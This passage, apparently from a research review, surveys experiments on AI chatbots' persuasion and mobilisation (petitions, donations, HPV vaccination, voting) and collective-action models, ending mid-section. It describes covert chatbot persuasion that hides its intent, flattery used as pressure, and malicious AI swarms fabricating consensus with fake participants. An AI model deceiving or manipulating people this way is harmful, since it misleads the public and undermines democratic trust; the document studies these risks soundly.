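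The information strategy still moved people to act, producing more than two-thirds of the combined strategy's effect. The choice of strategy made little difference to signing, with effects all within 7.5 points of each other, while effects on support varied more than tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. One plausible explanation is that most of the effect on signing came from what the eight strategies shared: several minutes of attention to the petition and a direct request. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly suggest that getting people to engage at all may be a bigger obstacle than finding the right technique.

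The narrow range also matters for the ethics of campaigning, because it suggests that a campaign could have avoided the more manipulative techniques and lost few signatures. Telling a stranger after three messages that they are the kind of person who acts is flattery meant to pressure them into acting. Helping someone plan when to fill in a form puts much less pressure on them, and it came within 2.5 points of the combined strategy.

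### Changing minds and moving supporters

The two experiments found no clear link between how much the AI changed people's attitudes and how much it increased signing. A link would be expected if AI got people to act by changing their minds. Across the 15 versions in the first experiment (five models, each with three kinds of instruction), the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

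Fifteen strategies in the first experiment and eight in the second are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A standard formula gives 95% intervals of roughly −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79, respectively, so the results do not rule out a moderate link, or even a strong one in the second experiment. The estimates for the individual strategies are also noisy. With about 1,000 people per strategy, an estimated effect on signing could be wrong by nearly four points in either direction, and the best and worst strategies were only 7.5 points apart. Random error of that size would hide much of any real relationship.

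A separate comparison makes a strong link less likely. The researchers asked people how much they had learned from the conversation. Versions from which people reported learning more also changed attitudes more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between reported learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16. The small number of versions was therefore enough to reveal one strong relationship, although that relationship was easier to detect because the effects on attitudes varied more than the effects on signing.

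These correlations compare versions of the AI, not individual people, so a person's opinion of a petition could still affect whether they sign it. Opinions before the conversation seem to have mattered a great deal. Hackenburg and colleagues separated people who already supported their petition (in the first experiment, those who scored above 5 on a seven-point scale) from everyone else. The AI changed attitudes mainly among non-supporters but increased signing and other action mainly among supporters.

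This fits the distinction between changing minds and mobilisation. Someone who moves from 2 to 4 on the seven-point scale raises average support but still has no reason to sign, while someone who stays at 6 may sign. An instruction that works well on one need not work well on the other, which would explain why the effects on support and signing did not go together.

The researchers checked whether half of this pattern arose simply because strong supporters have little room to move up the scale, and found that this did not account for the difference. But the analysis was exploratory, meaning they had not committed to it before collecting the data, so it needs confirmation in an experiment designed for the purpose.

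If the pattern holds, a campaign that wants signatures should send its chatbot to people who already agree. Relying on experiments about attitudes would lead it to target the wrong people, because in those experiments an AI is rated most persuasive when it wins over opponents.

### Raising money against professionals

Neither petition experiment compared AI with a human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* made that comparison with charitable donations. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, the fundraising firm that also supplied canvassers for the paper's contest over opinions, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. The firm had collected £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The conversations lasted a median of 10 minutes. Afterwards, each of the 2,888 people who had talked with a canvasser or the AI could donate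 any part of a £1 bonus.

The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus (about 21 pence per person), and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points (about 7 pence). These averages include people who gave nothing, so they don't show how many more people donated.

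The AI's lead over the canvassers was 14.7 pence, with a 95% interval from 11.3 to 18.1. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI, and its donors gave 12.9 pence more on average. Since nobody could give more than £1, the additional donors can explain at most about 6 pence of the lead. Larger donations must explain the rest, which is more than half.

The paper's summary describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is much less certain than the AI's lead over them. The control group had only 341 people, so the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, and the true ratio could be well below or well above three.

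It is not clear how the AI got people to donate. People rated their conversation partner on seven ways of encouraging a donation, which matched the seven individual strategies from the petition experiment. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven. Its largest lead was on helping people plan, even though it was instructed to concentrate on impact. It may have used several techniques anyway, or people who felt convinced may have rated it highly on everything.

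The contest also involved very little money. The £1 was a bonus that people had just received for taking part, and giving it away is easier than finding money in a household budget. The effect did not last either. When the researchers offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

### Actions that cost more

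Signing a petition and giving up part of £1 take little effort or money, and people did both within minutes of the conversation. The first petition experiment also included a more tedious task, in which people could click on the screen up to 100 times to raise 3 pence per click for the organisation. The AI increased the number of clicks by only 2.3, worth about 7 pence, and the result was no longer statistically significant without the child poverty petition. By contrast, when people chose whether to leave the money they had raised with the organisation or switch it to another charity, the AI made them 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave it. The two effects are in different units, but they suggest that the AI has less influence on actions that take more effort.

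Vaccination is a better test because it can involve making an appointment, paying a fee and easing a parent's worries. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,671 parents of schoolgirls in China. HPV causes almost all cervical cancer, and these families had to pay for the vaccine themselves, at US$48 to US$183 a dose. The researchers randomly selected half of the school classes and gave parents in those classes access to a chatbot built on GPT-4 for two weeks. The other parents received only the usual local health promotion.

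In the chatbot group, 7.1% of parents booked or obtained a vaccination for their daughter, compared with 1.8% in the other group. Most of these were bookings that parents reported themselves. Official records confirmed vaccinations for 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other. Parents' willingness to vaccinate and their confidence in the vaccine did not differ detectably between the groups, so here too action rose without a matching change in attitude. The chatbot group also got a reminder with a link every four days, which may explain some of the increase.

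*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom whose children had not had the HPV vaccine or might not have. Talking to GPT-4o for at least three minutes raised parents' stated intention to vaccinate, but no more than official health leaflets did, and the effect had gone after 45 days. Parents who had used the chatbot were no more likely to report a vaccination, donate to an immunisation charity or, in the United States, click on a link to book an appointment. However, only 82 parents in the whole trial reported a vaccination by day 45, which is too few to rule out a modest effect.

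In the Chinese trial, nearly three-quarters of parents were already willing to vaccinate, whereas parents in the other trial put their likelihood of vaccinating at 27 out of 100 on average. Action therefore rose where most people already agreed, while intention rose where most were reluctant, as in the petition experiments. The trials also differed in many other ways, including the length of access and the reminders. The Chinese chatbot could also tell parents where to get the vaccine and how to book, which may matter more than argument to someone who is already willing.

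The evidence on diet is thinner. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week randomised trial of a nutrition chatbot, but only 81 people across three groups completed it. A trial that small can reliably detect only large changes. Diet is also harder to change in a single conversation, because people have to make the choice again at every meal.

Political scientists can measure voting better than other kinds of action because official records show who voted. Campaigns are already using AI chatbots to hold text conversations with voters, as CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* described before the November 2026 midterm elections. But searches up to October 2026 found no randomised trial of a persuasive language model that checked turnout against those records, and none on volunteering, protests or strikes.

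The closest experiments used chatbots that informed people without taking a side. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave 1,463 Californian voters either a chatbot or the official voter guide before the November 2024 election. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions correctly but had no clear effect on whether they said they had voted. Macdonald (2026) reports similar results from nearly 2,900 young Americans with no party affiliation. Their knowledge of the parties' positions improved by about 13 percentage points, but there was little effect on their voting intentions. In Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, an AI voter guide increased people's stated intention to vote, though the vaccine trials show that intentions are a poor substitute for records of what people did.

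Experiments with older technology give a sense of what to expect. *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?* (Mann, 2020) found that a reminder from a simple political chatbot raised turnout among its users by 1.8 percentage points. In a much larger experiment, with about 7.1 million people, text messages raised turnout by 0.25 points, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026). Messages from friends may do far better, as *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects* estimates that they raised turnout by 8.3 points, although the interval runs from 1.2 to 15.3. An AI that can hold a conversation might outperform a one-way text, but it doesn't have a friend's relationship with the voter.

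Strikes and protests are even less like anything researchers have tested. A striker gives up pay, a protester may risk arrest, and both usually have to act days after the conversation that persuaded them. Implementation intentions are meant to help people follow through after that kind of delay, but the petition form opened almost immediately, so the experiment hardly tested them. The Chinese vaccine trial is the closest comparison, since parents had to spend money and make arrangements. Its 5.3-point increase was mostly in bookings, and the parents were largely willing already. A reasonable guess is that AI could bring out some people who already want to strike or march, but would have much more trouble recruiting those who don't. Many willing people will also want to know whether their colleagues are coming, which nobody in these experiments had to consider before signing or donating.

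## Why effects are smaller outside experiments

In almost every experiment described so far, researchers recruited people, paid them and had them use a chatbot. A campaign or charity must reach people itself, hold their attention, persuade them, and hope that the change lasts until the vote or the next appeal. Losses at each step compound. If a campaign reaches 1 person in 100 and changes the minds of 1 in 10 of those, it has changed 1 mind in 1,000.

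### Reaching people

Political scientists have long separated reaching people from persuading them. John Zaller argued in 1992 that a person has to receive a political message before they can accept or reject it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to chatbots and argues that almost all earlier research measured only acceptance.

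They also measured acceptance, in two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Chatbots running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet argued for policies such as cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants. The chatbots were about as persuasive as a video of a teacher making the case or a real campaign advertisement. Whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or as a human made no detectable difference.

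The team then tried to recruit people to talk to a chatbot outside a survey. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements and got 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. Next they offered $1 to anyone who had a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw that offer, 73 (fewer than 1 in 100) wrote two or more messages.

Campaigns that text voters do slightly better. Vector Political, a Democratic firm that trains AI agents to text voters, told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million messages before the 2026 midterms and had over 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2%. Ace Parsi, a congressional candidate in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and got about 400 conversations, or 1.7%. These figures come from the campaigners themselves, and Vector has a commercial interest in its results.

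Few people reply, but a partner at Vector said that 10% to 20% of those who do stay in the conversation for at least an hour, far longer than in any of the experiments. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a group aligned with the Democrats, argues that some voters who would not talk to an organiser on their doorstep will talk to a chatbot. If so, AI may widen a campaign's audience even though most people ignore it.

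On social media, the platform's software also determines who sees an advertisement. *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) tested advertisements personalised by a language model. The wording alone could shift delivery towards the intended audience by up to 8%, but the platform's predictions of who would find the advertisement relevant limited the shift.

### What a persuaded voter costs

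Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost per persuaded voter as the cost of reaching someone divided by the chance of changing their mind. In their first experiment, support for the tuition policy was still about 5 percentage points higher after five weeks. The cheapest way to reach people, at $2.39 a conversation, was through Prolific, a website for recruiting survey participants. The cost per persuaded voter was therefore about $48 (2.39 ÷ 0.05).

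| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Chatbots come out cheaper than videos only because Chen and colleagues assumed that videos would lose far more of their effect outside experiments. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain when people saw it as a real YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. They used 1% for videos and assumed that chatbots would keep 100% of their effect, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

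At these prices, persuading a voter by video costs $1 divided by the share of the effect that survives outside the experiment. At the experts' median estimate of 14%, the cost is about $7. Videos are cheaper than even the cheapest chatbot if more than about 2% of the effect survives.

Some difference in the discounts is reasonable, since a viewer can look away from an advertisement, while someone who keeps typing is paying at least some attention. But the people who came from Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the survey participants did, so chatbots need a discount too. Simon cites the estimate to argue that AI has made persuasion very cheap, at least in theory, but it is weak support because it depends on the most pessimistic guess any of the experts made about video.

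Newer models may make the comparison more favorable to chatbots. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by three of the same researchers, found that the seven models it tested were more persuasive overall than standard campaign advertisements. A chatbot that changed twice as many minds would halve the cost per persuaded voter, but people would still have to reply to it.

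Reaching enough people is a separate difficulty. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain an estimated 5,500 votes. Showing the $1 offer on Meta to 130 million American adults would gain an estimated 57,000 votes, about 4 for every 10,000 people who saw it.

### Holding attention

A chatbot that people already use for other things does not have to recruit them, but it does have to get them to pay attention to politics when they came for help with a recipe or an essay. Experiments usually remove this problem. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most of them examine attitude change under "enforced exposure".

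*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment in which users chose what to talk about. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group had a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's view without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The second group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

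Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one overt conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force users to have an overtly persuasive conversation.

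The covert effect may have been zero. If the three groups were about the same size, a simple comparison between two of them has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations, well above the estimated effect of 0.034. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow the margin. Either way, the result makes a large covert effect unlikely in these conditions.

It is less clear why the effect was so small. The covert arguments may have failed to convince people, or the policy may have come up so seldom that users rarely encountered the arguments. A deployer could fix the second problem by having the chatbot raise the subject itself, which Kalla's chatbot did not do. The overt conversation also had the advantage of coming after the eight weeks, so its effect probably had less time to fade.

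The experiment covered one economic policy, and the chatbot always argued against the user's existing view. The experiment therefore did not test whether a chatbot can mobilise people who already agree, the group among whom AI was most effective in the petition experiments. A covert chatbot that encouraged supporters of a cause to act might have a larger effect, but only if the subject came up in conversation.

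### Moving people

In 2023, Change.org, a website where anyone can start a petition, added an AI tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) collected 1.5 million petitions to find out whether the tool helped. The study has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

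Change.org gave the tool to users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada eleven weeks before users in Australia. The researchers therefore used Australia as the control group and subtracted its change from the change in the other countries, a method called difference-in-differences. Because the countries were not assigned at random, the method assumes that they would have followed the same trend without the tool. The researchers found that their trends matched before the tool arrived.

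The tool clearly changed the writing. According to the researchers' classifier, more than half of the petitions written with access to it were AI-generated. The median petition grew by 54 words from a baseline of 110, reading level rose by about one and a half school grades, and petitions became more alike. Independent raters judged the petitions from people with access to be better written and more persuasive.

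But the petitions did no better. The share that attracted a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6.4 to 1.3, so the tool might have lowered that share and is unlikely to have raised it by much more than a point. The share that reached ten signatures did not improve either. According to the Italian news agency AGI, a separate analysis of the 4,611 people who wrote petitions both before and after the tool arrived found that they wrote longer petitions afterwards and got worse results on average.

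Isabel Corpus, who led the study, told AGI that people who sign a petition have usually come to it because a person or organisation they trust shared it, not because they were browsing Change.org. Someone who has an AI write their petition may also be less motivated to share it. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, the tool improved the text but did not help petitions find readers, which was the main difficulty for most of them.

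The result is consistent with the experiments in which chatbots raised signing by 13 to 20 percentage points. Those chatbots explained the petition, answered objections and asked directly for a signature, while the Change.org tool only wrote a page of text and left the petition's author to do the rest. The tool also used a model from 2023, and the researchers measured whether petitions gained initial support, not whether any grew very large. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a text's effect by how persuasive it seems. El Fraihi and colleagues similarly found that survey ratings of an advertisement's appeal can differ from what people do when they see it.

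### Keeping the effect

Researchers usually measure persuasion minutes after a conversation ends. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after one month. Chen and colleagues found that 57% of their chatbot's effect on a combined measure of opinion remained after five weeks. For the teacher's video, 56% of the effect remained, so the change lasted no longer after talking to an AI than after watching a person.

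*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has the longest follow-up. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted participants, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policy issues rated their opinions again. Between 5 and 10 months had passed since their discussions, and for half of them it had been at least 10 months.

| | Immediate effect (points) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (points, 95% interval) | Share remaining |
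|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

AI was still more persuasive than the humans, but its lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. The 14% is also uncertain, since dividing the ends of the interval by 12.9 gives a range from about 3% to 26%.

The contest over charitable giving had no detectable effect after four and a half months. The AI's lead over the canvassers was then 1.4 pence, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0.

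These figures suggest that most of the fading happens early. If an effect shrank by the same proportion every month and 14% remained after ten months, about 82% would remain after the first month, roughly twice the share measured at the one-month follow-up. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that a campaign should have its conversations in the last few days before a vote.

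The follow-up also answers two objections to the original experiments. One is that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, but they would have had little reason to keep that up ten months later. The other is that AI's long, fast replies left people no time to think of counterarguments. Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner, but AI's effect lasted at least as well as the humans' did.

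### What three million texts might achieve

Combining the steps gives a rough estimate of what a texting campaign achieves. The table's first two rows use Vector Political's figures, with the rate rounded. The last two rates are assumptions borrowed from other settings, because nobody has published these rates for campaign texts.

| Step | Rate | People remaining | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
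| Receive a text | – | 3,000,000 | Vector Political |
| Have a conversation | 1.2% | 35,000 | Vector Political |
| Change their voting intention | 10% (assumed) | 3,500 | Paid experiments in Canada and Poland |
| Keep the change for months | 14% (assumed) | 490 | Follow-up of UK survey participants |

The 10% comes from David Rand, a senior author of the election experiments, who said in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that roughly one in 10 respondents in Canada and Poland changed how they would vote. He stressed that these were intentions, not votes. In the United States it was about one in 25, which would reduce the 490 to 196. But a campaign that sent its texts just before the election would lose much less to fading and might keep most of the 3,500. Both assumed rates come from people who had agreed to take part in a study. People who answer a campaign's text may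 be different, since many of them probably support the candidate already.

That last possibility makes it harder to change minds but could help with mobilisation. In the experiment with 7.1 million people, ordinary text messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points. At the same rate, texting 3 million people would bring out 7,500 more voters, even if none of them replied. A campaign with a fixed budget for texts might therefore gain more from reminding its supporters to vote than from using AI to argue with its opponents. The AI's conversations may also be useful beyond the votes they change directly. Parsi's campaign received a transcript and a score for each one, and he telephoned many of the voters the system had rated as strongly opposed to him.

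### Whether the influence is missing or hard to see

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) treats the gap between experiments and elections as a puzzle. He argues that every campaign and intelligence agency in the world can now use models that out-persuade experts, so the effects should be visible if that ability carried over to real life. He finds no evidence of them and concludes that it has not carried over. Simon's point that it is hard to get people's attention would help explain this, and he thinks changing a view they already hold is even harder.

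The November 2026 midterms seem to support the view that AI persuasion has smaller effects outside experiments. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that campaigns and their allies spent over $187 million on AI-generated ads, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. Republicans sponsored most of them, but Democrats won comfortably, as many polls had predicted. Foreign influence campaigns that used AI also seem to have struggled to reach real voters.

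These advertisements are a poor test of conversational persuasion. Many used AI to alter real footage or show scenes too absurd to believe, which has little in common with a chatbot answering a voter's questions. The election also had no control group, so nobody knows whether the Republicans would have done better or worse without the advertisements.

Modest effects are hard to detect without a control group. Researchers needed millions of people to measure a quarter-point effect of text messages on turnout, and nobody could pick out 490 changed votes from a national result. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts to sway the midterms may also have gone unnoticed so far. An effect too small to notice could still decide a close race, but people would almost certainly have noticed a 10-point shift across the electorate.

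Campaigns have also had little time to learn how to use these systems. The consultant Katie Harbath told CBS News that campaigns are "still very much in the experimental stage" with AI texting. The most persuasive models in the contest with experts dated from 2025 and 2026, so the absence of visible influence by November 2026 is better evidence of how campaigns had used AI until then than of what they could do with it. Tadepalli's argument would be much stronger if AI conversations became routine and well-run field experiments still found no effect.

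His argument is weakest for assistants that people already consult. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and no campaign has to pay to bring them there. Chen and colleagues, who are sceptical about the present threat, expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them. Repetition could also offset fading. Suppose that someone had a persuasive conversation every month, that each had the same effect, and that 40% of whatever had built up survived to the next month. The total just after each conversation would settle at

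1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7

times the effect of a single conversation, and would never fall below two-thirds of that single effect in between. Nobody has shown that effects add up in this way, and people may grow tired of an argument they have heard before.

Kalla's experiment is the best evidence against this concern, because people used its chatbot for eight weeks and hardly changed their views. But the chatbot tried to persuade them only when one subject came up. The large effect came from overt conversation, which is what someone starts when they ask a familiar assistant how to vote.

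## How individual persuasion adds up to collective action

A campaign can estimate how many votes it gained by counting the voters it persuaded, since each vote counts whatever anyone else does. The size of a strike also depends on what each worker expects the others to do. If an AI convinces 50 workers in a factory of 1,000 that a strike is justified, 50 might strike, or all 1,000, or none. The petition, donation and vaccine experiments can't show which would happen, because the people in them decided alone.

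### Why people who agree may still not act

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a group can fail to get something that all its members want. If everyone benefits whether or not they contribute, each person does better by leaving the cost to others, which economists call free riding. Suppose that 500 households would each gain £1,000 from a flood wall costing £200,000. If they all pay £400, each comes out £600 ahead. But if protection increases in proportion to spending, one household's £400 buys £1,000 worth of protection, of which £2 goes to that household and the rest to its neighbours. Even if an AI convinced all 500 households that the wall was worth building, each would still be better off not paying. Olson's remedies were compulsion and private rewards for those who contribute, such as insurance that only union members can get.

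Researchers study free riding with public goods games, in which players decide how much money to put into a pot that benefits everyone. In *Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put three people and one bot in each group and told some groups that the bot was human. They conclude that cooperation depended on how the bot behaved, not on whether people thought it was human. An AI member might therefore encourage or discourage contributions much as a human member would.

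Uncertainty about others can stop people from acting even when they have no wish to free ride. Many would join a march of 10,000 but stay away from a march of 50, where they would achieve little and stand out. The game theorist Michael Chwe argued that they need common knowledge: each must know that the others are willing, know that the others know this, and so on. Suppose two colleagues would each strike only if the other did. One emails the other to say she will strike, but she hesitates because she can't tell whether he has read it. He may hesitate too, because he knows she can't tell. A public meeting solves this problem because everyone sees everyone else hear the same thing. Private chats with an AI don't create common knowledge, however persuasive the AI is, so a thousand workers could each leave one ready to strike but thinking they were the only one.

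People may also hide what they think. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification and used it to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who took part. When enough people pretend to support a government, its opponents underestimate how many others share their view. Believable news about what other people already think could then contribute much more to collective action than changing more minds would.

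### Granovetter's threshold model

The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a simple model of this dependence on others in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person in the model has a participation threshold, the share of others who must already be acting before that person joins. The threshold combines everything that attracts a person to joining or deters them. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure, for example, to have higher thresholds for striking than their tenured colleagues. Two people with the same threshold may have quite different politics, because the threshold doesn't measure opinion.

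Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the crowd's average threshold rises by only 0.01, but the riot ends with one rioter because nobody else is willing to join just one person.

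To generalise, let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is at most r. If a share r of the population is acting now, F(r) will act in the next round, so participation stops changing where

F(r) = r.

Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a normal distribution, a bell curve with most people near the average. With an average of 25% and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, about 1.9% of people have thresholds of zero or below and act without waiting for anyone. People with thresholds of up to 1.9% then join them, which brings the total to 2.7%, and the next round brings it to 3.2%. Growth stops at about 4.0%, because everyone with a threshold that low has already joined.

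Suppose a persuasion campaign then lowers everyone's threshold by one point, to an average of 24%. Participation starts at 2.3% and takes ten rounds to reach 11%. Five rounds later, almost everyone has joined. In a population with a standard deviation of 10 points, where fewer people have very low thresholds, the same campaign has almost no effect.

| Standard deviation of thresholds | Final participation, average threshold 25% | Final participation, average threshold 24% |
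|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 12 points | 4.0% | Nearly 100% |

Granovetter held the average threshold at 25% and varied the spread of thresholds around it. Participation rose gradually to about 6% as the standard deviation approached 12.2 points, then jumped to nearly 100%.

The campaign had the same one-point average effect on individuals in both populations, so an average persuasive effect does not by itself predict mobilisation. It also matters whose thresholds move. Suppose thresholds again start with an average of 25% and a standard deviation of 12, and an AI lowers only those of the more reluctant half of the population, by ten points. The average effect would be five points, five times that of the successful campaign, but participation would stay at 4% because the people it persuaded would still be waiting for at least 15% of the population to go first.

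Real crowds are probably less sensitive than the one in the square to small changes in who is present. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour reduced this sensitivity. Presumably someone occasionally acts before their threshold is reached, which makes up for a missing person.

### What AI could change

Persuasion can lower a person's threshold by making the cause seem more important or the risk smaller. A worker who learns from a chatbot that the law protects strikers from dismissal may need fewer coworkers to join before striking. In the petition experiments, AI increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause. Nobody measured these supporters' thresholds, but if they tend to be low, AI would have its largest effect on the people who can start a cascade.

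AI could also change how many people seem to be acting. One convincing impostor would restart the stalled riot, because the impostor and the window-breaker make two, which is enough for people whose threshold is 2. In the bell-curve example, adding fake participants equal to 1% of the population has the same effect as lowering every threshold by one point. Exposing the fakes later might not reverse the result, because by then almost everyone would be taking part, and there would be enough real participants to keep one another involved. Accurate information could also start a cascade if people had been underestimating how many others were acting.

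The effort of organising matters because people can free ride on those who do it. Someone has to write the leaflets, answer questions and find a date. AI can do much of this with little human effort. But the AI tool on Change.org made petitions longer and better written without helping them gain support, so making text easier to produce may not achieve much by itself. Easier organising may also make the number of campaigns less informative, because a campaign that anyone can produce in an afternoon no longer shows that some people cared enough to work for it.

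Finally, AI can talk to many people at once. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Thomas Schelling had already noticed that the same thresholds can support more than one stable outcome, while Granovetter asked where participation would end up if it began at zero. With an average threshold of 25% and a standard deviation of 12, participation can settle at 4% or near 100%. If 8% of the population start together, participation falls to 4%, but if about 9% do, nearly everyone follows, without any change in people's thresholds. An AI that could hold thousands of conversations in an evening might collect promises to turn up if 500 others do, then tell everyone when the total was reached. Human organisers have long collected pledges like this, and AI would mainly save them labour. People would still have to answer the messages, which very few did when campaigns texted them.

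### Fabricated consensus and AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) give the most prominent warning about fake participants in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need very little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Older networks of automated accounts posted the same text on a schedule, which made them easier for platforms to find. A swarm could instead have one account complain about a closed clinic in a parents' group while another jokes about it on a football forum.

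Schroeder and colleagues' main concern is what they call synthetic consensus. A swarm could plant the same claim in communities that have little contact with each other, then "like" its own posts, so that people who share few opinions all seem to have reached the same conclusion. Ten accounts run by one operator are no better evidence than one, but a reader who mistakes them for independent witnesses will give the claim too much weight and may repeat it, adding a real voice to the fake ones. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that swarms could push people into action by working at the edges of social networks, where mobilisation often begins.

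Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and their own historical example is weak evidence that such operations work. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues believe that AI can overcome the limits of human-run operations, such as their cost and slow pace. AI could plausibly produce more and better posts, but it is less clear that these would have spread much beyond that 1% of users, unless the AI agents could win followers in communities that the Russian operation never entered.

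There is little evidence that AI swarms are already in use. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which studies African countries, concludes that components such as memory and adaptive planning are emerging, but that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous, self-reinforcing swarms are widely used.

Swarms could also prevent collective action, even if everybody knows about them. Someone who would join once 10% of people were taking part will wait until 20% appear to be if they assume that half of the visible supporters are fake. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads distrust, and that opponents can discredit real people by accusing them of being bots. A government that wanted to stop its citizens from protesting might find doubt about a movement's size as useful as any argument against the movement.

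### Tipping points in groups of people

Experimental evidence supports the idea that a small group can overturn an established norm. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed each pair the same picture of a face. They earned money if they typed the same name for it and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon agreed on a name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one.

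In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, the attempt failed, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% or more, most of the other members adopted the new name. The largest unsuccessful minority was 21% and the smallest successful one was 25%. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

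Centola and colleagues stress that 25% is not a universal figure. In their model, the tipping point is lower when people remember fewer past encounters and higher when they are attached to the old convention. Earlier theories and observations had suggested anything from 10% to 40%. Choosing a name for a face is also much easier than joining a strike, since nobody risks a job and every player gains by matching the others. Still, the result suggests that fake accounts might matter most in small groups. Ten of them would make up a quarter of a chat group with 30 real members, but no operator could plausibly run enough to make up a quarter of a country's population.

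More recent experiments have put language models into groups of people. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of 24 play a similar game over 40 rounds, describing an abstract figure made of geometric pieces. Players earned more when their descriptions were more alike, and they knew that any partner might be an AI. The agents had no instructions to promote anything.

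| AI agents in the group of 24 | Final agreement compared with the all-human group |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8% higher |
| 8 | 23% lower |
| 12 | 14.5% lower |
| 18 | About 4% higher |

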